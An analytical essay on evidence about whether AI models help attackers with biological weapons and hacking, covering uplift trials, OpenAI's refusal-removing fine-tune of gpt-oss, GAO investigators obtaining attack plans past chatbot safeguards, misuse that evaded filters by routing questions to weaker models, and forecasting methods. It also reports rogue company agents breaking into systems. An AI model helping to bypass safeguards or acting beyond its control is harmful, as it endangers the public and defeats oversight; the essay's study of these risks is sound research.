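The first uplift experiments tested written plans. In 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the research organization RAND had 36 people plan biological attacks. Some had only the internet, and others also had one of two unnamed language models. Plans made with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only plans and plans made with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The participants used versions of the models that sometimes refused to help.

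OpenAI ran a larger study the same year, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. It used a version of the closed model GPT-4 with weaker guardrails. Access to the model raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. These differences were not statistically significant either. Both studies tested capability and are now mainly of historical interest, because their models were much weaker than today's.

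AI has since begun to help beginners a great deal with written problems. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments biology problems to solve at a computer. Those with access to several closed models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.6 to 6.9). They outscored experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts had also answered, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The result also depends heavily on a few people, because just ten of the 57 participants answered all the multiple-choice and short written questions.

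Almost 90 percent of the study's participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

Experts may benefit too. In 2026, Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Plans written with Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, scored 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those written with only the internet, but even the best plans were not fully workable.

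### Eight weeks in a laboratory

A person who can write a good plan may still be unable to carry it out. According to a post for METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 had by early 2025 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But nobody knew whether a beginner could use such a model to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

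*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. The nonprofit Active Site ran it in the summer of 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Half could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading closed models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus and had to find the right methods and materials for themselves. The scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

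The main question was how many people would complete all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, compared with five of the 76 without it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82 percent | 78 percent |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69 percent | 55 percent |
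| Assembling DNA (core) | 16 percent | 18 percent |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18 percent | 12 percent |
| Measuring RNA | 10 percent | 7 percent |
| All three core tasks | 5 percent | 7 percent |

None of these differences is statistically significant. But the people with AI did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored, which suggests that AI helped a little. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Their original plan did not include this pooled analysis, so it deserves somewhat less trust than the main result.

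The trial was too small to reliably detect a moderate effect on the core tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The same few people also tended to succeed at all the core tasks. Participants had to grow cells before they could try to produce the virus, so anyone who produced the virus and assembled the DNA had completed every core task. If success at producing the virus had been unrelated to success at assembling the DNA, only about 2 to 3 percent of each group would have managed both. The actual figures were two to three times as high. Forecasters who multiply average success rates will therefore underestimate the abilities of the most capable beginners, who matter most.

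This trial provides evidence about the capability and completion links but little about access, because the researchers had already removed that obstacle. Participants were therefore in much the same position as someone using an equally capable open-weight model without refusals.

A real attacker would face some difficulties that the participants did not. The trial supplied a fully equipped laboratory, kept the tasks separate and simplified some of them. Hong and colleagues caution that their results do not show that anyone could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project alone. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks, study at home and ask other people for help, none of which the trial allowed.

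### Bad advice or clumsy hands

Whether this result applies to better models depends on why AI helped so little. Better models might not change much if beginners failed because laboratory work takes practice, but if they failed because the models gave them bad advice, the result was out of date as soon as the advice improved.

Hong and colleagues found evidence for both explanations. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because some techniques are easier to learn by watching. The models also gave wrong answers often in the DNA task, and beginners may not have known enough to notice.

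In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials for the DNA task, but many of them had also requested wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 people had both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt. Of these, 12 (41 percent) succeeded, compared with 16 percent of the whole AI group. The researchers also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants.

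Better advice might therefore have made a large difference to this task. Sixty people in the AI group requested materials. If all of them had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same 41 percent rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better with their hands. Even so, bad advice seems to explain much of the poor result, and a trial with current models could well find more uplift.

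Some biologists think the need for practice was never much of an obstacle. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience among scientists at SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. The trial partly supports their argument. Five people with no AI and almost no experience completed the core tasks in eight weeks, but 71 others did not, even with everything they needed in the room.

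### The most dangerous gpt-oss OpenAI could make

The trials above used closed models, or models whose makers RAND did not name. The best direct evidence about an open-weight model comes from a test that OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to do what a skilled attacker might do after downloading the weights. They assumed the attacker could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

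First they trained the model to comply with harmful requests until it refused almost none. Then they made two specialized versions, one trained on biology with access to a web browser and the other trained on hacking exercises. They compared both with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of danger. For biology, a model reaches "High" if it makes beginners meaningfully more able to create a known biological threat.

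The biology version gained substantially from the training. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four outside tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 overall and roughly three to five points better than a leading open model from DeepSeek that could also browse the web. It beat a human expert baseline on long written questions but did worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

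The hacking version gained little. Without hints, both it and o3 failed every exercise that required a series of attacks across a simulated network.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that even the altered model did not reach the High level in either field. OpenAI was judging a product it wanted to release, but the published comparisons support the conclusion reasonably well. The test results were less reassuring about access than about capability. The refusals were easy to remove, and the case for release depended on what the model could do without them.

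The result also fits Active Site's trial, because o3 was one of the models participants could use. If OpenAI's best efforts produced a model roughly equal to o3, a beginner using it in the summer of 2025 would probably have gained no more than the people in that trial. That is indirect evidence that the most dangerous version of gpt-oss was not yet giving beginners decisive help.

Wallace and colleagues list several ways they might have underestimated the model. An attacker might have better data, give the model better tools, or train it further on the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out. Most of the tests used harmless questions as substitutes for dangerous ones. The researchers also did not give rival open models the same malicious training, so those models may be more dangerous than the comparison suggests.

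Open models have clearly become better at hacking since gpt-oss, which could not complete a single simulated network attack without help. GLM-5.3 has completed three and has also broken into Firefox. The tests were different, but the gap is too large for that to fully explain it.

It is harder to establish where open models stand in biology. OpenAI was treating one of its closed models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in July 2025. If open models trail closed ones in biology by about as much as they did in hacking that year, six to ten months, some would have matched ChatGPT Agent by the middle of 2026. Matching it would not prove that a model could help a beginner make a weapon, but it would mean that OpenAI's reason for releasing gpt-oss no longer applied to the best open models. Wallace and colleagues warned of this kind of gradual build-up across releases.

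### Getting past a chatbot's safeguards

A determined user can sometimes get past a closed model's safeguards. In the spring of 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, reports that they obtained feasible attack plans from all four, two for bombings meant to cause mass casualties and two for attacks on the electrical grid. Each plan took less than 12 hours to obtain. The requests triggered safeguards every time, but the investigators got around them with common techniques.

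This is strong evidence about access. Claude's safeguards failed here, although simple techniques had never worked against them in Anthropic's own tests of misuse for hacking. The results may differ because companies guard some subjects more closely than others, and because outside investigators try harder than a company's own testers.

The test is weaker evidence about capability. GAO checked with experts that the plans were feasible, but also found that the information in them was not new. The models added speed, putting that information together in hours instead of weeks or months. GAO did not have a second team plan the same attacks without AI, so the time saved is an estimate. Nobody carried out the plans, so the test does not show whether the attacks could be completed.

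Tech Against Terrorism has tested a wider range of models. It put terrorism-related requests to 27, according to *"Tell me how to make a bomb": Terrorist use of conversational AI*, a review by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague. A third of the models gave answers that Tech Against Terrorism judged helpful to terrorists. The review does not say how many of the 27 were open, so the result cannot show whether open models were more likely to give such answers. The test also measured access more than capability.

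### People who have asked for help

Tests show what could happen if someone tried to misuse a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers real misuse of its closed Claude models that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including the five biological cases mentioned earlier.

All five cases involved working scientists, mostly with some connection to a state institution, who had evaded Anthropic's ban on users in their countries. Two cases involved potentially dangerous changes to viruses, one involved how a family of viruses escapes the immune system, and two involved toxins. None looks like a terrorist plot. Any of this research could have a legitimate medical purpose, and Anthropic writes of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm."

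The cases are therefore weak evidence about intent, but they are more useful on access and capability. Anthropic's filters stopped the most dangerous requests in the first two cases, so one of the scientists spent several weeks using only the company's weakest models, which Anthropic judged to have given mostly clerical help. But a newer model, Opus 5, drafted a complete research proposal for another user in about an hour. The filters also let the toxin work through, because Anthropic had designed them mainly to stop beginners from making known weapons.

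Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, called the cases "chilling examples," according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic presents them as evidence of state-linked research that could be misused and "not of the imminence of biological threats." Anthropic's reading seems closer to the facts, because when it reviewed 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

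The hacking cases are much harder to explain innocently. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian intelligence, targeted more than 20 organizations and used AI at every stage of its operations. A criminal group broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic concludes that individuals can now run campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Anthropic had no comparison group, but completed thefts are better evidence than any test that such attacks can be completed. But nothing in Anthropic's report came close to mass death, and the hackers mostly wanted secrets or money.

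ICCT has identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025. Its review analyzes twelve violent plots in which people used chatbots. ICCT also cites interviews in which Boko Haram militants told Cambridge University researchers that they used chatbots to improve their explosives and tactics.

These cases show that some people who want to kill turn to AI, so they are relevant to the first link. They don't show that AI has made more people want to kill, or that any of the plots depended on it. They also show that some plots are detected, but not how many are missed, because ICCT could only include plots that had been discovered.

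### Who gets caught

Almost everything known about attempted misuse comes from closed models, because their developers can see what users type. The main exception among the studies above is OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, in which the company acted as the attacker.

| Evidence | Models | Links it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Written uplift trials, 2024 to 2026 | Closed, apart from RAND's two unnamed models | Capability |
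| Active Site's laboratory trial | Closed, filters off | Capability, completion |
| OpenAI's worst-case test | Open (gpt-oss) | Access, capability |
| GAO's covert test | Closed | Access, some capability |
| Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark | 27 models, not separated in ICCT's account | Access |
| Anthropic's misuse report | Closed | Access, capability, completion for hacking |
| ICCT's review of plots | Chatbots, not separated by type | Intent, detection |

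This visibility bias can badly distort the record of real attempts, but it does not affect the experiments, because the researchers chose the models and observed the results. Suppose that 100 people seek a model's help with a weapon, 40 using closed models and 60 using open ones on their own computers. If companies catch half of the first group and investigators find 5 percent of the second, the record will contain 20 cases with closed models and three with open ones. A reader would conclude that closed models account for 87 percent of attempts, although 60 percent of the people used open models.

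The bias can also make safeguards look more successful than they are. If better filters lead 20 of the 40 people using closed models to switch to open ones, the number of known cases falls from 23 to 14, although just as many people are still trying.

Anthropic's report contains evidence that some people do switch. In the first biological case, researchers reached Claude through an unauthorized platform, and the platform's developer modified it to send biology questions to models with weaker safeguards. The developer also wrote a test that failed if a forbidden question reached Claude. In another case, someone building military targeting software ran a model on an internal network while also using Claude. Anthropic learned of these other models only because the users also relied on Claude.

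Developers of closed models can't see all misuse either. Some business customers use Claude under agreements that keep Anthropic from retaining their data, and the platform in the first case exploited such an agreement. Skilled attackers also disguise what they are doing. Anthropic regards openly stated malice as a sign that a user is not very sophisticated, so the users who are easiest to catch may be the least dangerous.

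Arrests provide a partial check, because police can find an open model on a suspect's laptop. But police usually discover plots through some other mistake, and a careful attacker working alone makes fewer of those.

### The weight of one trial

The main result of Active Site's trial shows why direct evidence is worth more than the nudification record. Nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without. The two groups were almost the same size, so if AI made no difference, each of those nine successes was about equally likely to come from either group. If AI doubled the chance of success, two successes in three should have come from the group that had it. If AI quadrupled the chance, four in five should have. The probability that exactly four of the nine would come from the AI group follows from the binomial formula:

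| Effect of AI on the chance of success | Probability of four out of nine | Likelihood ratio in favor of no effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 percent | 1 |
| Doubles it | 10.2 percent | 2.4 |
| Quadruples it | 1.7 percent | 15 |

A forecaster who had thought a fourfold effect and no effect equally likely would now give the fourfold effect only about a 6 percent chance. Her expected effect would fall from 2.5 times to about 1.2 times. If the risk from beginners is proportional to their chance of success in the laboratory, her estimate of that risk should fall by about half. A forecaster who had been choosing between a doubling and no effect should lower her estimate by only about 14 percent. The nudification record produced a likelihood ratio of about 1.06 in the earlier illustration, and it has little bearing on whether AI helps people in a laboratory.

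The calculation uses only nine people's results, and the pooled data suggest a modest benefit. It also applies only to beginners and to models from mid-2025. The improvement in written scores and the reanalysis of the trial both suggest that the models of late 2026 provide more uplift, although neither measures it. The trial is therefore good evidence against large uplift in 2025, but it is much less certain whether large uplift is absent now.

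Some direct evidence is less informative. GAO's result would be likely whether the risk of catastrophic misuse was high or low, because a chatbot's safeguards can fail even if its advice wouldn't let anyone kill thousands of people. Much the same is true of the plots ICCT describes. Both sources are more relevant than fake nudes because they deal with the right kind of attacker or harm, but neither comes close to measuring whether AI can give an attacker decisive help.

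A stronger test would repeat Active Site's trial with more participants and a current open-weight model whose refusals had been removed. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase in success from 6 to 12 percent, researchers would need about 350 participants in each group, more than four times as many as Active Site had.

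## Forecasts of an event without precedent

Every trial, test and plot described so far concerns one part of an attack. To estimate the probability of catastrophe from this evidence, forecasters have surveyed experts, priced imagined disasters as an insurer would, worked backward from an imagined attack, and weighed expected deaths against expected benefits. They make little use of small harms that have already happened, and almost no use of fake nudes.

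### What expert panels estimate

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) describes the largest study so far of expert views on AI and biological weapons. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change if language models acquired certain abilities. In the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert's estimate is 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if models could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

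| Condition | Median expert | Median generalist |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 percent | 0.38 percent |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5 percent | 0.7 percent |
| AI helps a tenth of non-experts make influenza virus, writes plausible attack plans, and helps non-experts obtain hazardous DNA | 2.3 percent | 3 percent |

The test score raised the experts' median forecast fivefold but did not quite double the generalists'. Evidence that beginners could do the laboratory work raised both nearly eightfold. The generalists' caution about tests looks sensible after Active Site's trial, in which beginners did little better with AI than without it, even though one of the models they used had outscored most virologists on troubleshooting questions.

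The same model, o3, may already have met the condition in the second row. If the experts' 0.3 percent allowed for that possibility, someone who held both median views could have given it at most a 20 percent chance, because 20 percent of 1.5 percent is 0.3 percent. That person should have raised their estimate sharply when o3's scores came out, unless they had come to think the test was a poor guide to laboratory work.

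The question covers any human-caused epidemic, including one whose makers never used AI, so none of these figures is an estimate for open-weight models. Even if AI caused the whole increase from 0.3 to 1.5 percent, only part of it would involve models that people can download. The institute also asked how much various mitigations would reduce the risk. That depends heavily on the type of model, because a filter on a company's servers doesn't affect copies on other people's computers.

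The Forecasting Research Institute later checked some forecasts against the result of Active Site's trial. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters (generalists with excellent track records) predicted the result more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology did. After seeing the result, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. They also predicted that the risk would double if a future trial found that AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed.

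That last answer shows how much of the risk they thought depended on beginners. If a share *s* of the risk rises in proportion to beginners' success and the rest stays the same, then

(1 − *s*) + 5*s* = 2

and *s* is a quarter. The other three quarters would have to come from something else, such as trained scientists, states or accidents. This is only a rough reading, since a trial result might also change forecasters' minds about experts, but it suggests that even a dramatic laboratory result would move their estimates less than it first appears.

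The forecasters' estimates moved closer together after they saw the trial result and one another's answers. They may have agreed more because they shared evidence or because they deferred to one another, and only shared evidence is a reason to trust the estimates more.

### The 2026 panel

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute put broader questions to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in the ninth wave of its regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. One question concerned an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports median estimates of the chance of such an event by the end of 2050 of 62 percent among experts, 70 percent among superforecasters and 35 percent among the public. The median expert also gave a one-in-four chance that the event, if it happened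 at all, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two expert medians gives about a 16 percent chance by that date.

Much of this probability covers events other than deliberate mass killing. Forecasters most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. They mentioned deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often, in the same tier as transport accidents.

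Another question was about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, which would mean over 800 million deaths. The median expert's answer depended heavily on how fast AI improves:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08 percent | 1 percent | 2 percent |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1 percent | 5 percent | 10 percent |

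Evidence about the speed of progress could change an expert's estimate for 2050 by a factor of five, far more than any fact about existing misuse of image models could.

Some forecasters thought a catastrophe on this scale was unlikely because smaller "warning events" would lead governments to impose protections first. In forecasting losses from cybercrime, many also cited deepfakes as a cause of more fraud. The median expert expected losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $70 billion in 2031 if AI progress is rapid, or $46 billion if it is slow. These deepfakes trick people into sending money, so they share nudification's technology but not its motive.

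The survey closed before the disclosures of autumn 2026. *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026) reports that rogue agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into hundreds of corporate and government systems during the year. A panel surveyed now might well give higher estimates for AI-driven harm. But a company losing control of its own agents is a different risk from a terrorist using a downloaded model, so forecasters should estimate the two separately.

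### Scoring a forecast of 1 percent

The institute can score some of its forecasts fairly soon, although the result can depend on how a question is worded. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

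Scoring forecasts of catastrophe is much harder. A common measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting an event as 1 and its absence as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives an epidemic a 0.3 percent chance each year and another gives it 1.5 percent:

| Yearly forecast | Score if no epidemic | Score if an epidemic happens |
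|---|---|---|
| 0.3 percent | 0.000009 | 0.994 |
| 1.5 percent | 0.000225 | 0.970 |

The two forecasts differ by a factor of five, but a year without an epidemic separates their scores by only about 0.0002. Each such year favors the lower forecast by a likelihood ratio of 1.012, so it would take nearly 250 years without an epidemic to favor it by 20 to 1. A single epidemic would favor the higher forecast by 5 to 1.

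Forecasters can show that they are well calibrated, meaning that events to which they give a 1 percent chance happen about 1 percent of the time. Showing this takes hundreds of questions, nearly all about more ordinary events. A good record on those questions is some reason to trust a forecaster, but it may not predict accuracy about unprecedented events. Someone who correctly predicted how well students would perform in a laboratory could still be badly wrong about how many people want to start an epidemic.

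Estimates vary widely between surveys. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* describes a June 2026 study in which MIT researchers consulted 272 experts from 37 countries. The experts rated 18 of 24 categories of AI risk as at least 10 percent likely to have catastrophic outcomes between late 2025 and late 2030 if nothing changed. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in those five years would be at least 85 percent.

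The risks overlap, so the implied risk is actually lower. The study's definition of catastrophe also starts at around a million deaths, far fewer than a tenth of humanity. Even so, the numbers are hard to reconcile with an expert median of 0.3 percent a year for an epidemic that kills 100,000. The choice of panel and the wording of the question probably explain much of the gap. Scoring the forecasts will not show which panel was right until some of these events happen or fail to happen over a long period.

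### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Carpenter and colleagues raise the more basic objection that nobody can list all the events that a numerical forecast of AI catastrophe is supposed to cover. They sort possible catastrophes into three classes: those that have already happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has thought of. An event can leave the last class but can never return to it, provided that people record what they imagine.

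In these terms, the Lucretius problem (the writer Nassim Taleb's name for it) is the mistake of treating the first class as complete. To see how this affects an estimate, consider a standard insurance model, in which events of each kind arrive at some average rate and each causes a loss of random size. The expected yearly loss from each kind is its rate multiplied by its average loss, and the total is the sum over all kinds. The figures here are invented:

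| Kind of event | Class | Events a year | Average loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake sexual image of a real person | Observed | 100,000 | $10,000 | $1 billion |
| Biological attack with a model's help | Imagined | 0.001 | $1 trillion | $1 billion |
| Something nobody has thought of | Unimagined | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

An analyst who counts only observed losses would estimate the total at $1 billion, even though the first two rows alone add up to $2 billion. Better records of fake nudes would make her figure for the first row more precise but would not reduce this error.

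If an event is possible but has not happened yet, an estimate of its rate based only on the past record will be too low. An event with a yearly chance of 0.1 percent would be absent from 99.6 percent of all possible records 4.3 years long, and the estimate from any of those would be zero. In nearly all the others it would have happened once, and the estimate would be 23 percent a year, 230 times too high. These errors cancel out when averaged over every possible record, but a government has only one record to use.

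As a remedy, Carpenter and colleagues propose "dark speculation," a repeating process with two separate teams. One team, which might work for a government, an insurer or a nonprofit, writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. The other team, made up of underwriters, who assess risks for insurance companies, then estimates how likely the catastrophe is and how much damage it would do, taking account of any real events in the meantime. The first team combines the underwriters' estimates, publishes the result and writes another story.

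Under an existing program, the US federal government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that scatters radioactive material over Atlanta, specifying the street corner, time of day and wind direction. No such attack has ever happened. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, urges the government to run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

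Detail can correct exaggerated fears as well as complacency. The claim that AI could help a terrorist kill thousands sounds plausible when stated generally. Once the story has to include a laboratory, a supply of chemicals and a means of release, an underwriter can question each step, and a government can see which one it could block. The teams have to be independent because people may find a vivid story more convincing if they wrote it themselves.

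In the Atlanta exercise, however, insurers estimate what the bomb would cost but not how likely it is. This limits the exercise's value as a precedent, because the dispute over open-weight models is mostly about likelihood. Underwriters normally set probabilities from past claims, and they would have almost none for AI-enabled attacks. Adding up stories is also difficult, because two stories about a nerve agent on a train may describe the same risk, and counting both would overstate the total.

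Probabilities produced this way take at least as long to score as a panel's. But the government could test the underwriters on past disasters whose outcomes it had hidden from them, and it could compare estimates from several teams working separately. If those estimates differed a hundredfold for the same story, nobody should rely much on their average.

### Predicting what the first attack will look like

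In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has gone badly wrong and work out how it happened. The Belfer Center published one in October 2026 about the first major terrorist attack that AI makes possible. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions and two hypothetical scenarios. Casper, a co-author, told Pazzanese that they wanted to help prevent such an attack or, if one happened anyway, to speed up an informed discussion about how to prevent another.

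They count an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Some laws on advanced AI use the same thresholds. The casualty threshold is far below mass death, and the financial threshold is a hundredth of the one in the 2026 expert survey. A single cyberattack by terrorists could meet the financial threshold without killing anyone.

Casper predicts that a very large attack of this kind will probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. This describes what an attack would look like if one happened, so years without an attack are no evidence for or against it. One attack would settle it if investigators could find out which model the attackers used.

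They would also need to agree beforehand on what "poor safeguards" means. After an attack, people will be tempted to say that any closed model that helped had poor safeguards, since they evidently failed. The prediction could hardly be wrong by that standard. The GAO's investigators got attack plans from all four of the leading chatbots they tried, so a loose definition might already cover all four. They would do better to set a threshold in advance, such as how many hours a skilled tester needs to get past a model's safeguards.

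Casper and Kamachee, who co-wrote the paper, also studied deepfakes together, but its predictions may not depend on that work. According to the Belfer Center's summary, which does not mention deepfakes, the paper is based on current evidence about how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to an attack. When Casper explained to Pazzanese which harms he expects, he cited the biological, chemical and cyber risks that AI companies and government institutes already test for. The deepfake record would be relevant to a prediction about distributors, since it shows how slowly a hosting site may remove dangerous files, but it would be of little help in predicting how an attacker would use them.

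Fieldwork among terrorists could change a forecast much more. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) draws on interviews that Juelich, who also co-wrote the pre-mortem, conducted in the summer of 2025 and early 2026 with former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group. They told her that the group had begun using AI years earlier, and she reports that it now uses AI in combat and daily operations. Her findings are a good reason to raise an estimate of how many violent groups will try AI, but using it to run an insurgency is very different from using it to make a weapon of mass destruction.

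### Weighing expected deaths against benefits

A government cannot decide from a probability alone whether a model should be public. In 2025, a writer whose main fear is that AI systems will take control from humans tried to answer that question for models that could significantly help amateurs with biological weapons. The writer compared a world where such models are open with one where they exist only as closed models with good safeguards.

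The writer used COVID-19, which killed about 30 million people, as the baseline for estimating the cost. The writer guessed that open models of this kind would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points and cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would cause only 30,000, so reaching 100,000 requires either a bigger increase or some chance of a pandemic much worse than COVID-19. At $1 million to $10 million per life, the deaths would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. The writer doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights could match that.

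On the other side of the balance, open weights let researchers outside the AI companies study advanced models and make the public more aware of what AI can do, both of which might reduce the danger of a takeover. The writer put the chance of a takeover at roughly 30 percent, and expected about 20 percent of humanity to die from takeover and other causes, or some 1.6 billion people. Open release would then save more lives than it cost if each year of it reduced those expected deaths by more than

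100,000 / 1,600,000,000 ≈ 0.006 percent

or about one part in 16,000. The writer thought that the benefit was probably large enough, but called it too uncertain to justify campaigning for release, given the certain-looking cost in lives.

The conclusion depends almost entirely on how many deaths one expects from takeover. If someone expects a thousandth as many, open models would have to reduce those deaths by about 6 percent every year, which is much harder to believe. Someone who thinks takeover is impossible would see only the harm from open models.

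One reader thought that the estimated increase of 0.1 points was too low. Another suggested it was too high, because terrorists already have cheap ways to do enormous damage and rarely use them, which suggests that few of them are trying to kill as many people as possible. A third found little sign that safety researchers used the largest open models, since most worked with small ones. If so, developers could keep their largest models closed without hindering safety research much.

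This last point is unusually easy to check, because anyone can count which models appear in published research. The rest of the estimate is nearly impossible to score, because it is the difference between a world with the open models and a world without them, and only one of those will exist. Even a pandemic traced to an open model would not show how many such pandemics to expect. The writer acknowledged that the figure was quite uncertain and depended a lot on the number of bioterrorists who are at least slightly competent. The figure could also rise if others copied a well-publicized attack.

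### Where a fact about nudification would enter

Suppose that researchers learn something new about nudification tomorrow. It could change a few of the inputs to these forecasts:

| Forecast | Inputs that could change |
|---|---|
| Expert estimates of biological risk | Whether safeguards on a public model hold |
| The 2026 expert survey | Fraud losses, and how quickly governments respond to warnings |
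| Dark speculation | Losses from image abuse, and ideas for new scenarios |
| The pre-mortem | How developers and hosting sites are likely to behave |
| The cost-benefit estimate | How much protection closed weights and good safeguards would add |

A forecaster who already expects safeguards to fail would barely change her estimate if another one broke, but she could change it a good deal if one lasted. For example, if the yearly risk were 1.5 percent when attackers can get a capable model without safeguards and 0.3 percent when they cannot, a forecaster who was 95 percent sure that they can would estimate the risk at 1.44 percent. New evidence about whether they can would raise that estimate to 1.5 percent at most, but could lower it to as little as 0.3 percent.

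If a popular image model stayed public for two years and many people tried but nobody got it to produce nudes, she might lower her 95 percent to 70. Her estimate would then fall to 1.14 percent. She would first want to know whether the method could work for language models and whether the people trying had good alternatives, since users largely ignored Stable Diffusion 2.x when an easier model was available.

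Government response times could also matter, mainly to forecasters who expect warning events to bring protections before a catastrophe. If the new platform rules sharply reduced image abuse within a year, these forecasters could cite at least one case of AI harm leading to an effective law. If abuse kept growing, they would need other evidence, such as how governments responded to earlier weapons plots and outbreaks.
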